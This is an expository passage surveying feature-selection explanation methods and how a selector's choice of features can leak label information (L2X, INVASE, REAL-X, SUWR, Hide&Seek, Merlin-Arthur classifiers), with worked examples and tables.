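Turgeman and Tirer analyse a simple case in which each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the two clouds differ only in where their centres lie. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging the training examples of that class, and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited data, it reaches the Bayes error. With limited data, its estimate of each centre is slightly off in every dimension, and these mistakes add up. The paper proves that, for any finite training set with equally many examples of each class, reducing the number of dimensions without moving the centres closer together lowers a close approximation to the classifier's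 error. Dropping features whose average is the same in both classes is one such reduction.

Their formula also covers a subset that loses some information. The table applies it to 2,000 features and two subsets of 1,000. The first subset omits only irrelevant features, while the second also omits some relevant ones, which reduces the squared distance between the centres by about 11%.

| Features used | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 training examples | Unlimited examples |
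|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 2,000 | 13.8% error | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000, nothing lost | 10.6% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000, some information lost | 12.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |

With 1,000 examples, even the subset that loses information predicts better than the full input, but with 10,000 it no longer does. Whether a subset improves a trained predictor depends on both the features and the amount of data. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with neural networks that classify noisy photographs. Cleaning up the images first reduced errors, but by less when training data were very scarce or very plentiful.

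### A benchmark with a perfect selector

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand measured the effect on six artificial problems from earlier work on selectors. Each input has eleven independent, normally distributed features, and a known formula gives the probability of each of two labels. In the first three problems, the formula uses two to four of the features. In the other three, the sign of the eleventh feature, called the control-flow feature, decides which of two formulas from the first three problems applies. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained one predictor on all eleven features and another on the output of an oracle, a selector that shows exactly the features the formula uses for each input. They used 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, and averaged the results over five runs.

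The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Problem | What determines the label | All features | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Syn1 | Product of two features | 0.578 | 0.700 |
| Syn2 | Squares of four features | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Syn3 | Sum of four separate terms | 0.854 | 0.903 |
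| Syn4 | Syn1 or Syn2, by the eleventh feature | 0.558 | 0.818 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 or Syn3, by the eleventh feature | 0.662 | 0.823 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 or Syn3, by the eleventh feature | 0.692 | 0.902 |

In every problem, the predictor does better with the oracle's subset than with all the features. The subset keeps all the information about the label, so an ideal predictor would score the same on both, and the differences come entirely from how imperfectly the predictor fits the data. On Syn1, the predictor with all the features does not do much better than guessing. Neither of the two relevant features gives any information about the label on its own, which makes them hard to find among nine irrelevant ones.

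The differences are largest in the problems with a control-flow feature, where the oracle's mask also indicates which formula applies. As in the three-bit problem, this is not leakage. A predictor without the oracle has to learn from examples that the sign of one feature changes the role of the others.

These scores are no evidence that a selector learned from data would help as much. The oracle had the formula that generated the labels, which is exactly what the other predictor was trying to learn. (The benchmark also tested learned selectors, with more varied results.)

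### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal predictor with the best one in a limited family V, such as all linear models or all networks of a given design. Conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y|X), is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach from X. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best prediction without any input:

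I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase V-information, which violates the data processing inequality. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information about a label as the original text, but a language classifier can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

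Like decryption, feature selection can make information usable to a model that could not use it before. Let V be logistic regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each bit and converts the total into a probability. In the three-bit problem, this family cannot make the contribution of a depend on c. With all three bits, it does best by weighting a and b equally and ignoring c, which leaves 0.734 bits of uncertainty and gives 70% accuracy. Now let a selector show c and the bit that the label copies, while the hidden bit contributes nothing to the total. The same family then reaches 0.469 bits and 90% accuracy. Usable information doubles from 0.266 to 0.531 bits because the selector has used c to choose between a and b, which logistic regression could not do. High accuracy from selected features may therefore come largely from a computation inside the selector that the features themselves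 do not reveal.

A fixed subset cannot produce this gain if the family can ignore individual features. Logistic regression can give any feature a weight of zero, so its best predictor using all the features is at least as good as its best using only some. Any advantage of a fixed subset must then come from training, as in the example of the two clouds. Xu and colleagues treat this effect separately, by bounding the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The bound grows with the family's flexibility and shrinks as the sample grows.

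*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) estimates the usable information in written explanations rather than in words selected from the input. The estimates range from −0.222 on a set of film-review sentences to 0.178 on school mathematics problems, with values close to zero on five other tasks. True usable information cannot be negative when the model family can ignore the explanations, so the negative estimate must come from imperfect training or estimation. It may still matter in practice, since it suggests that the explanations made the trained model worse.

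The same reasoning applies to human readers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that an explanation computed from the features is redundant for a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has those features, but can help people who cannot extract everything the features contain. A doctor with two minutes to read a long patient file might decide better from five highlighted sentences than from the whole file, even if the highlights omit something relevant.

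Estimates of usable information also depend on how the predictor was trained. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that these estimates assume the predictor is trained and tested on data from the same distribution. To estimate the usable information in document fragments, a model would therefore first have to be trained on fragments selected in the same way.

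## How can a selected subset seem to hold more information than its features do?

Any five fixed yes-or-no traits leave a botanist with at least 4.97 bits of uncertainty about which of 1,000 species a plant belongs to. That limit no longer holds if the traits can differ from plant to plant. Suppose a colleague examines the whole plant, picks three traits from a list of thirty and reports their values. There are 4,060 ways to pick the three traits, so the colleague and the botanist could agree on a code that gives each species its own combination. The botanist could then name the species from the choice of traits alone, ignoring their values. A selector and a predictor trained together can learn such a code without anyone intending it.

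### The loophole in the objective

Chen and colleagues' method, L2X ("learning to explain"), looks for the selector that maximizes I(X_S;Y), where S is now the set of k features that the selector chooses for each input. In their paper Y is the output of a classifier, but the reasoning is the same for the true label. In practice, training adjusts the selector and a predictor q together to maximize the average of log q(y|x_S). The predictor receives the input vector with the hidden features set to zero.

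For a fixed subset, this objective measures how much information the selected values carry about the label. When the subset varies by input, "X_S" is ambiguous because it can mean the selected values alone or the values together with the fact that the selector chose them. The predictor receives both, since the blank positions show which features were left out. It needs this mask to match each value to its feature, but the mask also reveals something about whatever information the selector used to choose the subset.

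Chen and colleagues offer a proof that the optimal selector picks, for each input, the features whose values best predict the output. Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, traces an error in it. The proof equates the probability of the selected values with the probability of the values and the mask together, which is wrong when the mask varies. Writing M for the mask, Karner splits the information that the predictor receives into two parts:

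I(Y; X_S, M) = average of log₂ [p(y|x_S)/p(y)] + average of D(p(Y|x_S, M)‖p(Y|x_S)).

The first term is the contribution of the values and the second is that of the mask. Training that maximizes the total gives no preference to either term.

In Karner's example, the label is the parity of two fair bits, and the selector shows the first bit if the label is 1 and the second bit if it is 0. Neither bit alone gives any information about the parity, so the full 1 bit of information about the label comes from the mask and none comes from the values.

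### A worked example

In the three-bit problem, suppose the selector shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. The predictor then always receives the bit that the label copies. The mask also reveals c, because a is visible only when c = 1. If the predictor can read the mask, the uncertainty about the label is 0.469 bits, the same as with the full input, even though the selector never shows c.

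A reader who sees "a = 1" without knowing how the selector chose it gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, because that is its frequency among all inputs with a = 1. But the selector shows a only when the label copies it, and in those cases the label is 1 with probability 0.9. This reader's log loss is 0.637 bits, which is 0.168 bits more than that of a reader who knows the selector's rule. Of the 0.531 bits of label information that the explanation seems to hold, only 0.363 come from the feature values, and the other 0.168 come from the mask.

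This difference does not affect accuracy. With or without the mask, the best guess is that the label equals the visible bit, and this guess is right 90% of the time. A reader who ignores the mask is underconfident in that guess.

The values' contribution can even be negative. Suppose the selector shows the wrong bit each time, b when c = 1 and a when c = 0. A predictor that uses the mask can learn that the visible bit is irrelevant, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who ignores how the bit was selected still expects the label to match it 70% of the time, so their loss is 1.126 bits. The values contribute −0.126 bits and the mask 0.126, for a total of zero, so the mask carries information even though the explanation as a whole provides none about the label.

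### How much a mask can carry

A selector that chooses exactly k of d features has C(d,k) possible masks, the number of ways to pick k things out of d, so the mask can carry up to log₂ C(d,k) bits. In an image of 784 pixels, the choice of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits and the choice of two can carry up to 18.2, both more than the 3.3 bits of entropy in a label with ten equally common classes.

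*Have We Learned to Explain?* shows what this implies for joint training with a penalty that grows with the number of features shown. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never shows more than one feature. The selector classifies the input itself and signals the class through the feature it chooses, so showing more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The problem remains when labels are noisy, because a mask can also encode a set of class probabilities. With two classes, choosing one of 784 pixels could signal 784 levels of confidence.

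Karner compares this capacity with what the feature values can convey when a linear model computes its output from independent, normally distributed features. For the values to convey 4 bits about the output, the visible features must account for 99.6% of its variance. The choice of 8 features out of 16 can carry 13.7 bits. Karner expected this comparison to indicate when L2X explanations leak, but in the experiments it did not. Capacity is an upper limit, and training may not produce an explainer that uses it.

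*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reports an experiment in which L2X learned to encode the label in its choice of pixel. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When L2X selected a single pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. The researchers then scored the same pixels with a second model, which had learned to predict from randomly chosen pixels and so could not have learned L2X's code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

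INVASE, a similar method that can show a different number of features for each input, fell from 93.1% to 50.3% in the same test. L2X's accuracy also dropped on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. It was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the second model. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether their selections gave enough information for a diagnosis, and on average ranked L2X last.

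### Two definitions of leakage

In the examples so far, the choice of features adds information to the selected values. Two papers from 2024 make this idea precise. Puli and colleagues, who call leakage "encoding", define it using conditional dependence. A selector leaks if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on whether the selector made that choice, given the selected values.

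They prove that this holds exactly when two conditions are met. The selected values must leave it uncertain whether the selector would choose these features, and the label probabilities must depend on whether it does. The selector that shows only a or only b meets both conditions. It shows a for half of the inputs with a = 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 in that half and 0.5 in the other.

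The conditions also explain why some varying masks are harmless. If the selector shows c along with the bit that the label copies, the visible values determine its choice, so the mask adds no information. If it picks a or b by coin toss, the values do not determine the choice, but the choice is unrelated to the label.

Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish label leakage from feature leakage. A selector has neither if, for every selection that can occur,

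p(y|x_S) = p(y|x_S, M) and p(x_R|x_S) = p(x_R|x_S, M).

When the first equation holds, learning that the selector made this choice does not change the label probabilities, so there is no label leakage. When the second holds, learning it does not change the probabilities of the hidden features, so there is no feature leakage. A selector is free of leakage only if both equations hold.

For a selector that computes a definite mask from the input, label leakage coincides with the definition of Puli and colleagues. Feature leakage is broader. Suppose the coin that decides between a and b is itself a hidden feature of the input. Anyone who sees a and knows the selector can then tell how the coin fell, which is feature leakage even though it reveals nothing about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated, but the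 coin example shows that the leaked feature itself must be informative about the label. Label leakage does imply feature leakage for any selector that has no access to the label, because its mask can change the label probabilities only by changing the probabilities of the hidden features. They also forbid feature leakage for a reason that does not involve the label, which is that if a reader can infer a hidden value from the mask, the selector has not really excluded it.

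Their example uses two independent fair bits and a label equal to their sum.

| Input | Label | What the selector shows | Labels possible from the value alone |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | First bit = 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Second bit = 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Second bit = 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0, 1 or 2 |

The selector hides five of the eight values. But all four masked inputs are different, so a predictor that has learned the selector's code can recover both the label and the hidden bits without error. For example, when the selector shows neither bit, the predictor can infer that both are zero. A reader who uses only the revealed values has a log loss of 1.25 bits, not much better than the 1.5 bits of someone who sees no features.

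### Position, prediction and control flow

Puli and colleagues describe several forms of leakage. In position-based leakage, the location of the selected feature signals the label, regardless of the feature's value. They imagine a selector for telling bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows this rule can predict the diagnosis as well as they could from the full record. The single pixels on MNIST work in the same way.

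Prediction-based leakage is harder to notice because the selected value seems to support the label. The selector uses the full input to predict which class is likely, then shows the feature that most strongly indicates that class on its own. For example, in the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the words "not great" give the verdict on the film, but "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review on its own. A selector that predicts a negative label based on the full review may therefore show "terrible". The reader sees a plausible word and cannot tell that it describes the day. If the review had praised the film, the selector would not have shown "terrible", so the choice of that word reveals the verdict.

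Control-flow leakage occurs when the selector uses a control-flow feature to decide what to show but does not show that feature. The selector that shows only a or only b uses c in this way. For the input a = 0, b = 1, changing c from 0 to 1 changes the explanation from "b = 1" to "a = 0" and the likely label from 1 to 0. Neither a nor b has changed, so the explanation does not show why the label changed.

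The usual training objective encourages this omission. *Have We Learned to Explain?* considers labels that follow a decision tree in which each leaf uses a different set of features. The mask then identifies the leaf, so also showing the features that led to it would increase the penalty on selected features without improving the prediction. At the optimum, a jointly trained selector never shows control-flow features, meaning those that serve only to choose the branch. In the paper's experiments on three artificial problems, L2X showed the control-flow feature on 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE on 38% to 47%. The authors attribute these cases to imperfect optimization and, for L2X, to a feature limit high enough to include it without worsening the prediction.

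Leakage can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and pick out the words that mattered. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. They instructed the model to include every word on which it based its selection. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Any selector can leak in this way if its choice depends on features it does not show.

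### Selectors that see the true label

The selectors discussed so far use only the input, so by the data processing inequality, an ideal predictor can't do better with their selections than with the full input. Some explanation methods also take a class as input. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, score each feature by its effect on the output for a chosen class. If a researcher chooses the true label as that class, the selection depends on information that the input may not contain.

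Jethani and colleagues prove that such a selection can outperform the full input by hiding features that count against the observed label. In the film review example, 90% of reviews containing "superb" are positive, compared with 50% of the rest and 70% overall. Suppose a selector reveals whether the word occurs only if that raises the probability of the true label above its overall level. For a review with the word, a positive label gets a probability of 0.9 because the selector reveals the word, and a negative label gets 0.3 because the selector hides it. For a review without the word, a positive label gets 0.7 and a negative label gets 0.5.

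The average loss is 0.534 bits, below the 0.734 bits of an ideal predictor that always knows whether the word occurs. This is possible because the probabilities for a single review add up to 1.2. A selector that does not see the label must show the same thing whichever label is true, so the probabilities add up to 1 and no such gain is possible.

These figures are for a reader who does not know the selector's rule. A predictor given the rule would do even better. With the rule, a review is certainly positive if the selector reveals that "superb" occurs, and certainly negative if it reveals that the word is absent. Uncertainty remains only in the 30% of cases where the selector shows nothing, and it averages 0.195 bits over all reviews.

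Using the classifier's predicted class instead of the true label removes this advantage on average, because the predicted class is computed from the input. Individual explanations can still mislead, since the method may omit evidence against the prediction. In a hypothetical example from Jethani and colleagues, a discharge summary records that a patient denies chest pain. Leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. A doctor who read only the highlighted words would be too confident, even if the classifier's estimate was sound.

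Jethani and colleagues also report that subsets selected by popular methods scored higher than the full input on clinical data when the methods used the true label. Leakage may not fully explain such a result, because the evaluation relies on a trained model, which may fit a subset better than the full input. Puli and colleagues attribute one of the results, on retinal images, to this kind of misestimation.

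### When leaking lowers the training loss

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extended the earlier results on joint training. They studied "switch features", which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. Temperature is a switch feature for a café's profit if profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales above it. A switch feature may also affect the label directly, as when an ice-cream seller makes sales only on days of at least 25°C. The result holds for any number of classes, whichever features matter in each range.

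The proof starts from the intended solution, in which the selector shows every important feature and the predictor uses only the values. It then changes the selector to hide the temperature whenever it is below 20°C, and the predictor to treat a blank temperature as meaning "below 20°C". The predictions are exactly as good, because only the range mattered, but the selector now shows one feature fewer on every cold day. This lowers the penalty and therefore the total loss, so the intended solution does not minimize the training loss.

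The same change works in the three-bit problem. A selector that shows c and the bit the label copies always shows two features. If it hides c whenever c = 0, it shows 1.5 features on average, and the predictor still reaches 0.469 bits. Hiding c every time reduces the average to one.

A selector can therefore leave out a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, without making predictions worse. If only the feature's sign matters and it is positive half the time, the selector can leave it out on at least 50% of inputs. Ellinson and colleagues stress that this shows only that such a solution exists, and that training may not find it. In their experiments on three artificial problems with a switch feature, training came close to this solution. INVASE identified the switch feature as important on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%. Correcting this one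 error would have raised the share of important features that INVASE found from 83–90% to over 99%.

Their own method, also called Hide&Seek, replaces hidden values with random draws from the data instead of a blank, so the predictor cannot easily tell a hidden feature from a visible one. During training, it mixes each feature with its random replacement in some proportion, which lets the selector and predictor learn together by ordinary gradient descent. On the three problems, it identified the switch feature at a median rate of 100%.

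The paper also argues that leakage is impossible in an idealized version of the method, where each feature is either fully visible or fully hidden, and hidden features are replaced with samples from their distribution given the visible ones. Its reason is that the predictor's input would then have the same distribution as the original data. This assumes the set of hidden features is fixed, but the selector chooses the set by looking at the features' values.

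A small counterexample shows why that matters. The input is three independent fair bits, and the label equals the third. The selector always hides the third bit. It shows the first two if their parity equals the label and hides them otherwise. Fair coin tosses replace all hidden bits, which is the distribution the idealized version calls for. The predictor's input then has the same distribution as the original data. Yet the parity of its first two bits matches the label 75% of the time, because it always matches when the original bits are visible and matches half the time when they are hidden. The original first two bits contain no information about the label, so everything the predictor gains comes from the selector's choice.

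The evidence that Hide&Seek avoids leakage is therefore experimental. In practice, it draws each replacement independently of the visible features, so a predictor has another way to detect replacements when features are correlated. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by raising the correlation between every pair of features in steps from 0 to 0.9, and the method still identified the switch feature on more than 99.4% of inputs. This is good evidence that Hide&Seek avoids the simple code in which a blank stands for a range of values, but the tests were not designed to find subtler codes, such as the one based on parity, and do not rule them out.

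## Can a selector be built that passes on nothing beyond the selected values?

Oosterhuis and colleagues derive the exact condition for a selector to be free of leakage. Let S be the set of features that a mask M shows. For every selection that can occur, the probability of choosing M may depend only on the values in S:

p(M | x, y) = p(M | x_S).

To pass on nothing beyond the selected values, a selector must choose a feature set S with the same probability for any two inputs that agree on the features in S, whatever their hidden values and labels. By Bayes' rule, the choice of S is evidence about a hidden bit exactly when the selector is more likely to choose S for one value of that bit than for the other.

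Two inputs are enough to prove that a selector leaks. In the three-bit problem, the label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, apart from noise. The inputs a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 have the same value of a, but a selector that shows only the copied bit shows a for the first and b for the second, so its choice leaks the value of c. A selector that shows c along with the copied bit does not leak, because its choice never depends on a hidden value.

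If a per-input selector meets this condition, the mask adds no information about the label beyond the selected values. The predictor's loss on fresh data is then an upper bound on the uncertainty about the label that remains given those values, as it is for a fixed subset.

### Why scoring the masks is not enough

A selector can score each mask using only the values that mask would show and still break the condition. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that dividing each score by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, makes each probability depend on every feature, because the total does.

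Suppose a selector shows one of two fair bits, a and b. Each bit scores 3 if it is 1 and 1 if it is 0, and the selector shows a bit with probability proportional to its score. When both bits are 1, it shows a with probability 3/6. When a = 1 and b = 0, it shows a with probability 3/4. A reader who sees a = 1 can therefore infer that b is 0 with probability 0.6, although each bit's score depends only on its own value.

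### Unmasking one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid the problem with a procedure called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which starts with every feature hidden. At each step, a model receives only the visible values and outputs a probability of stopping. If the procedure continues, the model uses the same values to choose one or more features to reveal, and these stay visible. The procedure ends when the model stops or after a preset number of steps, and the predictor then works from the visible features.

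The selector made every decision using only values that the final mask shows, so no hidden value can have affected the choice. This argument depends on the ban on reversion, because a selector that could look at c, use it to choose between a and b, and then hide c again would be the leaky selector from the three-bit problem.

In that problem, SUWR can show c first, then a if c = 1 or b if c = 0, and stop. This always shows two features and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the same as the full input. A selector that instead starts with a and b, stops if they agree and shows c if they differ also leaves 0.469 bits, but it shows 2.5 features on average.

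SUWR has to pick its first feature without using the input, since no values are visible yet. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this holds for any leak-free selector that shows exactly one feature, provided that every combination of values can occur. With two features, let p be the probability of showing the first, which may depend only on the first value, and q the probability of showing the second, which may depend only on the second value. The two must add up to 1 for every input. If we change the first value and hold the second fixed, q stays the same, so p must too. The same argument works with more features.

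Without leakage, a single feature in the three-bit problem therefore leaves at least 0.881 bits of uncertainty. The leaky selector reached 0.469 bits with one feature only because its choice revealed c. If the words of a film review could vary freely, a leak-free selector that highlighted one word would have to choose the word's position before reading anything. SUWR can read more of the review, but it has to show every word it reads.

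The restriction is weaker when some combinations of values never occur. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with three features, exactly one of which is 1. A selector that always shows only the 1 doesn't leak, because anyone who sees the 1 knows that the others are 0. SUWR cannot guarantee this selection, because it may have to uncover one or two 0s before it finds the 1.

### Does SUWR cover every leak-free selector?

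Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that when every combination of values can occur, SUWR can reproduce any leak-free selector. They found a solution only for problems with two binary features, and Lyu (2025) still presents the claim as a conjecture in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*. The conjecture is false for three binary features, and the following selector is a counterexample.

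| Input | Bits shown |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, either | First and second |
| either, 0, 1 | Second and third |
| 1, either, 0 | First and third |
| 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | All three |

Each of the eight inputs fits exactly one row. In the first three rows, the hidden bit has no effect on the choice, and in the last row nothing is hidden, so the selector does not leak. But SUWR must pick its first bit without seeing any values, and that bit stays visible for every input. Each of the three bits is hidden for some inputs, so SUWR can't reproduce this selector.

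Because of this difference, SUWR can need more features. Suppose the label records which of the five patterns the input matches, counting 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 as two patterns. The selector in the table determines the label by selecting 2.25 bits on average, whereas SUWR needs at least 2.5. The proof that SUWR never leaks still holds, but the claim that no other method avoids leaking when all combinations can occur is false.

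### The best trade-off without leakage

For a small problem with a known distribution, one can compute the best performance a leak-free selector could achieve, and a method that does better must be leaking. Oosterhuis and colleagues built such a test from ten fair bits arranged in five pairs. They defined the label by multiplying the two bits in each pair, adding the five products and squaring the sum.

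Under the leak-free condition, a selector is a list of probabilities, one for each possible masked input. Each bit can be 0, 1 or hidden, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 masked inputs. For each of the 1,024 full inputs, the probabilities of its masks must add up to 1. Thequantity to minimize, the squared error of an ideal predictor plus a penalty for each feature shown, is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Finding the best selector is therefore a linear program, which software can solve exactly. Solving it with different penalties gives a frontier, the lowest possible error for each average number of features. The calculation does not require the selector to work in steps, so the failure of the conjecture does not affect it.

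The researchers then trained L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network that selects features in several stages) on all 1,024 possible inputs and evaluated them on the same inputs. All four beat the frontier, and this can't be due to sampling luck because no inputs were left out.

TabNet predicted the label perfectly with only two features. Without leakage, perfect prediction takes at least 7.5 features on average, because a selector can skip the second bit of a pair only when the first is 0. But there are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten and only six possible label values, so the choice of features alone could identify the label. SUWR came close to the frontier without crossing it.

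### How well SUWR works, and what it costs

On the six artificial problems with eleven features, Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features. In the three problems with a control-flow feature, it showed that feature for every input. Its AUROC equalled the oracle selector's on the first three problems and was at most 0.008 lower on the others. In the problem for which they report the order of selection, SUWR learned to show the control-flow feature first, as the best SUWR selector for the three-bit problem does with c.

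SUWR was less good at leaving out irrelevant features. On Syn4, where the formula uses three features for some inputs and five for others, 20% of the features it showed were irrelevant. The experiment's setup also made the task somewhat easier for SUWR, because on five of the six problems the limit on steps equalled the largest number of features that any input needed, which nobody would know on real data.

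Oosterhuis and colleagues also tried SUWR on images. On pictures of clothing, it reached a higher accuracy with six patches of nine pixels than a fixed subset did with ten. On handwritten digits, its advantage over a fixed subset almost disappeared above thirty pixels. SUWR's selection steps can also be informative. For one image of a 3, the first three patches were not enough for the predictor to distinguish 3 from 8, but adding a blank fourth patch led it to predict 3. When the researchers filled that patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8.

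The main drawback is that the model has to run again at every step, so choosing one pixel at a time from a large photograph would take a very long time. The clothing experiment used patches to make the selections easier to see, which also reduced the number of steps. A selector that shows many features per step is faster, but it has to choose each batch without seeing any of the values in it.

### Training the predictor on random masks

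*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced REAL-X, a less restrictive approach. As Ellinson and colleagues describe it, the predictor first learns to predict the label from inputs with randomly hidden features. The selector then learns to find small subsets of features from which this predictor does well. Like the second model in the MNIST test of L2X, this predictor cannot learn the selector's code, because random masks are unrelated to the label.

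This does not stop the selector from using hidden features to make its choice. In the three-bit problem, the selector can still use c and show only the bit that the label copies. An ideal predictor trained on random masks then does as well as a reader who doesn't know the selector's rule. Its loss is 0.637 bits, well below 0.881 bits, the minimum for one feature without leakage. Showing c as well would lower the loss by another 0.168 bits. If the penalty for each feature is between 0.168 and 0.363 bits, the best REAL-X selector shows the copied bit and hides c.

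Random masking therefore removes codes that only a cooperating predictor could read, but it does not meet the leak-free condition. This explains how REAL-X could beat the frontier. Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless classify REAL-X as free of leakage because it always showed the features that switch between formulas. Passing that test rules out only one kind of leakage.

Ellinson and colleagues identify another weakness. The predictor has to work well with any subset the selector might try, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, reaching 2,048 with eleven features. A selector trained against a poor predictor may choose features that suit the predictor's mistakes.

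### A helpful selector and a hostile one

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lets the selector use the whole input but adds an opponent that exploits misleading codes. The names come from a type of interactive proof in computer science, in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted prover. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin is a selector trained to make Arthur give the correct class, and Morgana is a selector trained to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur is not told which selector chose the features and may answer "don't know".

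Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can then show Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he will wrongly answer "island". To avoid this mistake, Arthur has to stop accepting sea and sky as evidence, and Merlin has to find something that appears only in pictures of boats or only in pictures of islands.

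The same happens in the three-bit problem if we remove the noise. Suppose Merlin shows only the bit that the label copies, and Arthur answers with its value. Arthur is always right with Merlin, but whenever a and b differ, Morgana can show the other bit and make Arthur answer wrongly. If Arthur insists on seeing both c and the bit it points to, Merlin can always convince Arthur of the correct class and Morgana can never convince Arthur of a wrong one.

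Completeness and soundness measure how well this works. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. For the guarantee, Wäldchen and colleagues compute both probabilities separately for each class and use the lower value of each. The error rates ε_c and ε_s are 1 minus completeness and 1 minus soundness, respectively.

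### Fish and fruit

The selected values can be uninformative even when completeness and soundness are high. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures. One class contains six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture that shows six different fruits. The other class contains six pictures that each show one of those fruits and one picture that shows all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for pictures in the first class and a fruit for pictures in the second, whenever the picture has one, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on those same two, so both error rates are 1/7. But each particular fish appears in one picture of each class, so its presence carries no information about the class.

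Morgana has so few opportunities because all the misleading fish are in one picture. Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures this kind of imbalance. It is calculated from sets of pieces, where a piece is some features together with their values. For a given set, only inputs that contain at least one of its pieces count. One class is chosen as the first, and each piece's ratio is the share of these inputs in the other class that contain it, divided by the corresponding share in the first class. For the fish, the shares are 1 and 1/6, so the ratio is 6. Each of these inputs in the first class gets the highest ratio among the set's pieces it contains, and these ratios are averaged. κ is the largest such average for any set of pieces and either choice of first class.

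### The lower bound on information

Wäldchen and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of precision. Merlin selects values from a random input, and a second input is then drawn at random from all those that contain the same values. Precision is the probability that the two inputs have the same class. It measures how well the values predict the class for a reader who ignores why Merlin chose them. For two classes, the values give such a reader at least H(Y) − h(precision) of information about the class on average, where h is the binary entropy function.

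The bound also needs a measure of how good Morgana is. Consider inputs that contain a piece with which Merlin convinces Arthur of a certain class. The relative success rate, α, is the rate at which Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which Merlin does so when it is right, for whichever class gives the lower ratio. With r = κ/α and B the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, the theorem is

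precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + r·ε_s/B).

Suppose the classes are equally common, Merlin fails 5% of the time, and Morgana succeeds 1% of the time. The guarantee then depends on r.

| r = κ/α | Precision at least | Information at least (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.0% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 85.5% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 43.7% | None |

A guaranteed precision of 50% or less provides no information, because a random guess between equally common classes does as well. In the fish-and-fruit example, κ is 6 and α is 1, so the theorem guarantees only 36% precision, which is consistent with the true value of 50%. The guarantee approaches 50% as more fish and fruit are added, so no better bound of this form is possible in general.

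Anyone with test data can estimate ε_c and ε_s, but r is harder to estimate. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of pieces in an input, but if any set of pixels counts as a piece, an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. They assume that κ and α are moderate constants, and conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding a pattern with a large κ even if the data set contained one.

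α can also go wrong in a less obvious way. In another example from the paper, every picture in one class has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a certain number. The other class contains the same pixels hidden among many more. Merlin can show the few pixels easily, but to fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find a group with the right sum, and no efficient method is known for doing this in general. Arthur then looks sound even though the selected pixels are uninformative.

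### Tests on census records and images

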